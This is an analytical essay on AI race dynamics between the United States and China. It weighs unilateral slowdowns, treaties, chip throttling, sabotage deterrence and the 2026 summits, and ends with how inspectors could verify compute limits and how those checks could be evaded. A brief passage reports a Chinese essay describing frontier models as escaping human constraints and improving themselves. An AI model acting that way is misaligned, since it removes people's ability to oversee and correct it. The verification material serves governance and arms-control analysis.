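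If export controls fail, the margin narrows more slowly. If the American laboratory's advantage over its rival fell from 3.5 to 2, it would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival instead of 1.9. It could then slow by about 30% without falling below the rival's pace, compared with almost half before. New chips take time to obtain and install, so a government that watched for them would have some warning.

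### Stolen models and unmeasured leads

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing a model's trained parameters, copying research secrets or training its own models on the outputs of American ones. He says that frontier laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because it would give them time to improve their security.

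Strange Loop Canon doubts that espionage or stolen models drive Chinese progress, and notes that laboratories already guard models worth billions of dollars. Even if theft is a serious danger, racing does not solve it, because a faster leader has a better model to steal. Theft is still worse for a country that is using up its lead by slowing down. If a country has used six months of a nine-month lead and a stolen model cuts another three, its rival has caught up. A government would therefore do better to require strong security before it slows development than to hope that security improves during the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten points out that SB 53 already makes companies report how they protect unreleased models. Safety rules of that kind may lengthen a lead.

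A government also has to know how large its lead is. Bauschard argues that no single ranking can measure this, because different countries may be ahead in cyber defence, robotics, autonomous weapons and the use of AI in factories. An American company might have the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He would count a difference as a lead only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting one side attack weapons systems without the other being able to detect or counter the attack.

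Suppose a government believes it is nine months ahead and plans to work at half pace for 18 months, which would use up the lead exactly. If the true lead is six months, its rival draws level after a year and is three months ahead by the end. Regular checks would reduce the damage but not remove it, because a government working at half pace loses another month and a half if it takes three months to notice a change.

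One strength of Parrack's approach is that compute is easier to count than capability. A lead of several years in building data centres is also unlikely to disappear between one model release and the next. But a government cannot tell from a rival's compute how well the rival uses its chips or how much it has copied. A cautious government would set its pace by the lower estimate of its lead in months, avoid using up all of that lead, and use its advantage in compute to recover if it had guessed wrong.

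## The case that racing makes rivals race

Some critics of the race argument think a rival's pace depends on what the leading country does, whereas calculations of how long a lead lasts usually treat that pace as fixed. A government that sees a competitor rushing towards a decisive weapon will hurry to build its own, and may feel less urgency if the competitor holds back. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If the critics are right, a slowdown rule can affect foreign military programmes without binding them, because it changes what foreign governments fear.

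### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the United States has largely invented its opponent in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

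Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that the two countries compete. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that American companies were racing one another to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. Those leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

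China's planning documents fit this account. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy. On AGI, the five-year plan released in March 2026 goes no further than a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build superintelligence would require. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described officials in September as intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

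These sources are good evidence of what Beijing has told its ministries and companies to do, but weaker evidence of what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that concentrating on adoption suits a country with strong industry, while relying entirely on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. China might therefore put more into scale if chips became plentiful. Public documents also wouldn't reveal a secret programme.

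A country can also want military AI without pursuing superintelligence. Software for drones, targeting and logistics is applied AI, which Beijing promotes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. Even if that is right, the Chinese military can buy from other suppliers or adapt open-weight models. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument gives reason to doubt that China is about to win a race to superintelligence, but not that foreign militaries will keep using AI.

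### Signs of change in 2026

Chinese companies have become more ambitious since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. In the November blog post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that leading figures at Chinese laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement in public. Zhipu hopes that its next model will handle all of its own training, and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

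The Chinese government has also raised AI's political standing. Xi Jinping spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted this as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a central part of its geopolitical strategy. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) traced the warning in his speech to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Leaders who think this way might respond strongly to an American sprint, but they might also refuse to slow down regardless of what the Americans did.

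Yet Xi used the speech to promote open-source technology and challenge American influence over AI's rules, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Neither amounts to a bid for superintelligence. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, discussed an intelligence explosion, partly to warn that one could threaten human survival.

In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. That remains the best reading of the public evidence about the government, but the finding that influential people in China regard AGI as remote dates from 2025 and may no longer hold.

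### How talk of a race can start one

Even a false belief that a rival is racing can come true if both sides act on it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who had thought AGI unimportant might conclude from this that the Americans knew something he did not.

Race talk can also weaken the people in the rival country who favour caution. In July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the White House published its AI Action Plan, declaring in the first line that the United States was racing for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark cannot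 show how Chinese policy is made, but it suggests one way American rhetoric could affect it.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, says in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the idea of a race is hard to dislodge because it is a mental shortcut that sorts billions of people into "us" and "them" even where their incentives differ. A rival's progress is a reason to hurry only if winning is worth something. If whoever builds the AI will almost certainly die of it, there is no reason to build it first. When the risk is substantial but not overwhelming, each side may do best by building if the other builds and holding back if the other holds back.

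Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. The outcome then depends on what each side believes about the other, so exaggerating a rival's ambitions can provoke a race that neither side wants. Whether AI competition has this structure depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a winner would gain, and governments may disagree about both.

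Grace also observes that countries often settle on similar caution without a treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or edits babies' genes, although a country might gain an economic advantage from doing so. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. This counts against the assumption that rivals adopt every useful technology. But it is a weak precedent for military AI, which armies want now and can use without shocking their own public.

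Policies meant to win the race can provoke rivals more than speeches do. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises Anthropic's *2028* paper for assuming that the contest will be decided within about two years. He says people in AI governance have been telling him AGI is two years away ever since he entered the field in 2017. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding argues that if AI takes even ten years to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because the controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry and arrange its supply chains so that future controls cannot affect them.

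Ding's argument relies heavily on slow AI progress. He published it in May 2026, and Amodei says that by about that summer AI was speeding up its own development. But faster research would not by itself make an army reorganise faster, so Ding may be wrong about how quickly models improve but right about how slowly militaries change.

Winning the race might alarm rivals more than anything else. *winning arms races*, a piece on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible, have a better idea of how to build it, and feel they had to catch up before it was too late. In the piece's scenario, Xi declares a national emergency and China starts racing, which Americans had wrongly believed it was already doing.

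### The fear of a closing window

The plan to widen the American lead before slowing down could also provoke China. Stefan Bauschard, who thinks the United States must keep up with China, warns that an overwhelming lead would look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort while it still could.

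Taiwan matters because its leading chipmaker, TSMC, makes the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that an approaching American breakthrough could prompt Beijing to act against the island when it otherwise would not have considered it. He also thinks either government might consider cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centres if it was unsure who was ahead. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that the danger could arise earlier, if American technology controls leave a "cornered China" looking for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

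Katzke and Futerman make the most detailed case by accepting the racers' assumptions. If superintelligence is to give one nuclear power a decisive military advantage over another, it must be able to defeat the other's nuclear deterrent. A state that saw a rival building such a system would therefore regard it as a threat to its survival. It would have to attack before the system was ready, and it might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting its rival finish.

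They see only a few ways for the United States to race without running this risk. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but China could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time for safety.

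Attempts to secure the American lead could also make an attack more likely. China can keep up without fighting as long as it can steal American models, but if security is good enough to stop theft, force becomes one of its few remaining options. This complicates proposals for the United States to protect its models before slowing down, although leaving them easy to steal would not be a sensible way to keep the peace.

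Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and a strike on American data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

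A deliberate attack on American data centres therefore looks unlikely for now. A crisis over Taiwan that begins for other reasons is easier to imagine, and it would be harder to defuse if both governments thought the island's chips would decide who dominated the world.

The fear of an attack does not fit easily with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because a Chinese leadership that sees AI as an economic tool has little reason to bomb data centres to prevent superintelligence. The two claims are consistent only if American racing, or the technology itself, changes the minds of China's leaders. Slowing down would not entirely remove the danger, because the state that expects to fall behind has the most reason to strike first, and the United States might become that state if it used up its lead.

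### Old military goals and hidden intentions

The best reply to these critics is that China's military plans for AI are older than the current race. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for using AI in military command, simulations and equipment. That October, Xi Jinping told the Party congress to speed up the development of "intelligent" armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. All this came before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022 and before OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. A slowdown by American companies is therefore unlikely to end China's programme.

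But an old programme can still be a response to the United States. Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that PLA thinkers followed American defence projects closely and took great interest in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This only partly supports the critics, because the PLA was responding to what AI had proved able to do, and it would still know that after a slowdown.

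Governments also can't see one another's intentions. The Chinese government could not easily tell whether an American company had slowed down or was hiding its best model. If a rule capped research but let companies keep adding chips to serve customers, American data centres would keep growing, and in satellite images this would look much like racing. China might think the United States was building up compute to race later.

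Washington cannot safely assume that China isn't pursuing AGI just because Chinese planning documents don't mention it, since a government might omit its most important military project. Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it. A slowdown law with published limits and outside auditors should therefore do more to calm Beijing than a private promise between companies, though Beijing would still have to trust the auditors.

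### What would count against this view

If racing makes rivals race, an American crash programme should lead Beijing to pool its companies' chips, make AGI prominent in its plans and have its laboratories work more closely with the PLA. A visible American slowdown should make those steps less likely and slow the growth of China's spending on military AI. It might not end that spending, because China would still have its older military goals and other rivals.

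If China sped up its AI development during an American race, that would be poor evidence that racing makes rivals race, since people who think China will race regardless expect it too. The two sides disagree about what would happen if the United States slowed down, which it has not yet done. If China could see that an American slowdown was real and still launched a state programme for superintelligence within a year or two, that would count heavily against the critics of racing, unless the programme had another obvious cause, such as a crisis over Taiwan. It would also count heavily against them if PLA spending on AI grew at the same rate whether the United States sped up or slowed down.

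A Chinese slowdown that followed an American one would be hard to interpret. Chinese laboratories that learn from American models might release weaker ones because they had less to copy, even if their government was as worried as ever. Budgets, orders to pool chips and military contracts would be better evidence than model releases, because they reflect the government's choices.

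## The case for limits that bind rivals too

A government that limits its own military AI development can't count on rivals to do the same, because its laws don't bind foreign armed forces. Some supporters of a slowdown agree with their opponents on this, and conclude that governments should restrain rivals too, by agreement if possible and by threats if not.

Many of them see the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, applies this to governments as well as companies. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would fall further behind. If that is right, neither will slow down alone, and a promise to slow down is worth making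 only if it depends on the other side doing the same.

### What a national rule is for

A national rule can still be a first step. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has published a plan in which countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, now think it may be better to start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad. They think their domestic proposals, with some changes, are also promising for an international limit.

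A country that enforced its own cap on AI training would give treaty negotiators a working model. A treaty has to define a training run, settle how to count the operations in it, and decide what an inspector may see without learning a company's secrets. After a year of enforcing its cap, the country would have answers to these questions and trained inspectors.

Using the rule to bargain is harder. If the United States has already committed itself to half speed for good, China gains nothing by agreeing to slow down in return, so the law would need a condition. Congress could pass a cap that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one. The United States would then lose none of its lead if China refused, but it would gain no time for safety work in the meantime. Or Congress could start the cap at once and let it lapse after six months unless China joins. If both countries normally advance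 at the same speed, six months at half speed would shorten the American lead by three months. That is a lot to give up for a gesture, though the delay would also give the United States three more months to make its own models safer.

### A verified treaty

PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose models. It also wants an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve later training runs. A government that accepted this demand would not have to stop before its rivals did, so the usual objection that China would pull ahead during a pause does not apply.

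The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted such a treaty in detail. MIRI thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's stricter duties, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

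Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in registered facilities open to monitoring. This low threshold follows from the ban. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would therefore have time to find smaller clusters before their owners could do much harm.

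The draft also restricts research, because a cap on compute weakens as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. The coalition would therefore have to keep lowering its cap or stop the research that weakens it. MIRI proposes to ban the research, which is the hardest part of the plan to enforce because a few people can develop a better method without a data centre.

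The most common objection to such a treaty is that a government could sign it, cheat in secret and gain an overwhelming advantage. Amodei had this problem in mind when he wrote in January 2026 that he saw no way to enforce a halt. Treaty supporters reply that large projects are hard to hide and small ones are slow. Parrack's rule of thumb, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, supports them. A secret site with a hundredth of a country's chips would advance a tenth as fast as the country could with all of them, so a year of undetected cheating would gain about 1.2 months of full-speed progress.

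The reply works only if inspectors find the site within a few years, the cheater has no stolen breakthrough to build on, and a small gain is not decisive. If AI systems do most of the research and one discovery could set off rapid self-improvement, even a modest secret programme might be too dangerous to tolerate. MIRI's draft allows members to act against a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway, so the treaty would ultimately depend partly on force.

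MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) also describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely, but finds room for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how valuable AI is for global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Public opinion is less of an obstacle in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow.

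### Who gains from equal limits

"Mutual" limits can take very different forms, and even equal terms can favor the country that is ahead. Suppose the United States is six months of progress ahead of China and both countries agree to work at half speed. The lead is still six months of progress, but China now needs a year to cover it, so it waits twice as long to match each new American ability.

A shared ceiling on capability would eliminate the American lead, which proportional slowing would preserve. If the United States reaches the ceiling and stops, and China reaches it six months later, the two countries are level. If the ceiling then rises on a fixed schedule, they stay level for as long as both can keep up with it. American politicians who want both a mutual limit and a permanent lead will therefore prefer proportional slowing, while Chinese officials have good reason to insist on the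 ceiling.

A common cap on research compute falls somewhere between the two. China would no longer suffer from having fewer chips for research, but the United States would keep the advantage in deployment that Parrack counts on.

### Threatening to throttle

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from this conflict in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. The obvious thing to throttle is China's supply of chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute. Under the deal they propose, the United States would forgo throttling in exchange for a Chinese slowdown.

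Suppose, for illustration, that China would make 12 months of AI progress a year without interference, six if the United States acted to slow it, and eight under a mutual limit. China would refuse the limit if it expected 12 months of progress without it, but accept it if it expected only six. The United States must also hold off if China signs, because otherwise signing would only add a second restraint. A deal would slow the United States too, which makes the offer more attractive to China, since China will care about American progress as well as its own.

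The proposal differs here from Amodei's plan, which asks for tighter controls on China immediately. Washington has also been tightening controls already, which leaves it with less to threaten. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Washington can still offer to lift existing controls in a negotiation, but only if the president is willing to do so.

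The main objection resembles Ding's objection to chip controls: threats push China to do without American supplies, and once it can, the threats no longer work. There are already signs of this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build up their own chip industry. A defender of throttling can reply that Bessent also thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays from Reuters. If he is right, the threat still has value but loses a little every year, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

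A threat could also make Beijing less willing to sign anything. Chinese officials have long described American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country down, and people in China would see a deal signed under such pressure as surrender. The United States could make a deal easier to accept by offering something China wants, such as a shared ceiling, but it would then have to give up the lead that opponents of a slowdown most want to protect.

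### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a limit that needs no treaty. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the bid. It might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since each side knows that the other can do this, neither makes the bid.

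The three think that this deterrent already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate and which projects would provoke an attack. They also want governments to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They worry most about AI that improves itself with little human involvement.

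Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to see the AI progress they want to deter. A laboratory might make a breakthrough in methods that requires no new buildings, and its rivals would learn of it too late. Or they might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas nobody can identify the day when AI research becomes a threat to another state's survival.

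Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never depended on perfect information or exact red lines, and that frontier projects are big enough for foreign intelligence services to watch. This is a reasonable argument that states can detect a project, but a weaker one that they can avoid mistakes, because a state that can see a data centre still cannot tell what is running inside. If AI systems are the best hackers, a country that falls behind may also lose its ability to sabotage others.

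Where rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, a slowdown rule could reassure them that a country was not trying to build superintelligence, particularly if they could talk to the auditors. But the threat of sabotage would deter only the most ambitious projects. A government might risk a crisis to stop a rival's superintelligence, but it would be unlikely to do so over better targeting software, so most military AI development would continue.

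### Beijing's objections to Amodei's plan

Chinese officials and commentators rejected Amodei's proposal within days. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan adds that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The mistake is understandable, since the head of a leading Chinese company would be unlikely to publish such a plan without official approval.

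Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, raised the most substantial objection. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Amodei could answer that he does not expect China to cooperate unless it has fewer alternatives. But Xiang describes the plan correctly, and it offers China nothing in return for slowing down.

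Others doubted the motives behind it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-owned Global Times that American companies had grown nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. "No company will actually slow down," he said, since each wanted the others to slow while it kept going. The newspaper's report, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), argues that Amodei and his opponents in Washington share the aim of containing China. It cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%.

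Much of this is propaganda, and Global Times chooses its experts accordingly. Still, a slowdown law could prove Ma's prediction wrong. If outside auditors confirmed that American companies had slowed down, Chinese officials could no longer dismiss the idea as a trick, although they might still dislike its purpose.

None of these critics offered a slowdown on better terms or defended racing regardless of the danger. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper sound global governance. Singer thinks the rejection probably reflects current relations more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

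### What Beijing wants instead

China has its own proposals for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for systems that people can control and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. Both proposals emphasise developing countries' access to the technology, and neither would cap compute or capability.

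These proposals suit China, which is behind in chips and benefits from rules against withholding them. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position likewise suits the United States, which is ahead. Self-interest does not make either argument wrong, but it does mean that both governments can support "AI safety" while agreeing on almost no policies.

The November 2026 *Qiushi* essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide warned of an intelligence explosion and described signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. According to the blogger jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

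*Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking to its officials, so its editors are unlikely to have printed the essay's warning about loss of control carelessly. At the least, Chinese officials can now discuss that danger without seeming to repeat Anthropic's views. A government that thought the danger imaginary would see no benefit in a treaty limiting AI. But the essay does not commit China to any policy, and it also supported Beijing's established argument that the world needs shared governance. A Chinese rule that made the country's own laboratories stop at some level of capability, or an offer to discuss such a rule with the United States, would be stronger evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously.

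### The September summit

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but on much narrower matters than the pace of development. Their negotiators discussed it during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

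At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's account of the talks, according to which Xi proposed that they continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

The summit produced two arrangements on AI. The first is a regular US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which has no power to make decisions. The second is a channel through which either government can contact the other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up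 AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call over a working channel between the two governments might persuade Beijing that it was not an act of war. Zhang and Du argue for this kind of cooperation because it requires neither trust nor a slowdown. Both countries want to contain AI-driven cyberattacks before they spread through shared software and third countries. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and each government would remain free to build whatever it liked.

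The White House opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies it chairs in 2026, not to govern AI.

### Shenzhen and Miami

The White House had promised the next exchange of the dialogue by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Bessent said that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were still setting up the channel, but he mentioned no session. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December, so the dialogue may have missed its date, unless officials met privately or count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

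Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that both thought some framework, at least a minimal one, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Danish newspaper B.T. reports in *Trump* (2026), citing Reuters. He had warned on the same trip that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

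The result most relevant to armed forces came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the commitment, one covering "any military decisions" and the other requiring that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

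Xi spoke in more general terms. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report on the meeting, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), he called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. If the agreement is as Bessent described it, it goes further than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

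Even the broader version governs how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable they make it. A general who approves a target list that software drew up in seconds counts as "involved". Both countries could keep the promise and still develop military AI as fast as they can. Bessent saw no conflict between the promise and competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

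Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade, chiefly tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for the two leaders to meet. The best opening for AI may be a planned action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that both sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw it up. They could use it to define what counts as an incident or as human involvement, but neither has suggested using it to limit AI development.

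### What inspectors could check

Any mutual limit on development would depend on verification, which means each party checking that the others are keeping to it. A government can do some of this without a rival's permission by looking for large data centres in satellite images, estimating their electricity use, tracking equipment purchases, and recruiting spies. Other methods require the rival to let inspectors in or attach devices to its computers.

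A foreign government can see a large computing cluster much more easily than a small one. The table shows how long various training runs would take on 1,000 H100 chips at the speed assumed above. With cooling, those chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as about 1,200 American homes, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
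|---|---|---|
| Small image-recognition model (illustrative) | 10²⁰ | About 4 minutes |
| Start of monitoring in MIRI's draft | 10²² | About 7 hours |
| Ban in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | About 29 days |
| EU's threshold for stricter duties | 10²⁵ | About 10 months |
| Very large frontier run (illustrative) | 10²⁷ | About 79 years |

To finish the last of these in about three months, a developer would need 300,000 such chips and more than 400 megawatts, which nobody could hide for long. A treaty that limited only the largest runs could therefore rely heavily on satellites. The threshold in MIRI's ban is so much lower that a violator could exceed it in a month with one inconspicuous building, so inspectors would have to track the chips themselves.

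Timing a chip's replies can help to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away by cable. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away than it is. The test therefore confirms that a chip is in roughly the right region, provided that nobody has extracted the key. It doesn't show what the chip is doing, and a chip that has stopped replying could be broken, switched off or in a secret laboratory.

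At declared sites, inspectors could check the work as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think a combination of these layers could eventually let states verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but they say engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

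A monitoring device might record what passes between the chips in a data centre. The operator would declare what each job was, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. The sample could be small. If 1% of the declarations were false, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. It would be difficult to do this without giving the inspectors a copy of the model, which the operator would regard as theft.

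Rules about how a company divides its compute are harder to police than a cap on training. Serving customers and doing research can look much the same from outside, especially when AI agents do the research by writing code and running small experiments. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what the agents were working on.

Secret sites are the greatest weakness of shared limits. Inspectors could count new advanced chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and ask owners to account for each one. That would work better for future chips than for the millions already sold, some of them through smugglers. China would also have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors. Whistleblowers might report some of what inspectors miss, though a scientist at a secret Chinese military site would take a terrible risk by speaking up.

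The system would also miss small military models. A developer could train the image-recognition model in the table on a single chip in about three days, and many useful military programs are that size. Inspectors would have to search ordinary offices and army bases to find them, which no government would allow. Even large models are hard to control once they exist, because an army can copy one onto a few disks and adapt it in private.

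The promise made in Shenzhen would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army can switch from one to the other by changing the drone's software on the first day of a war.

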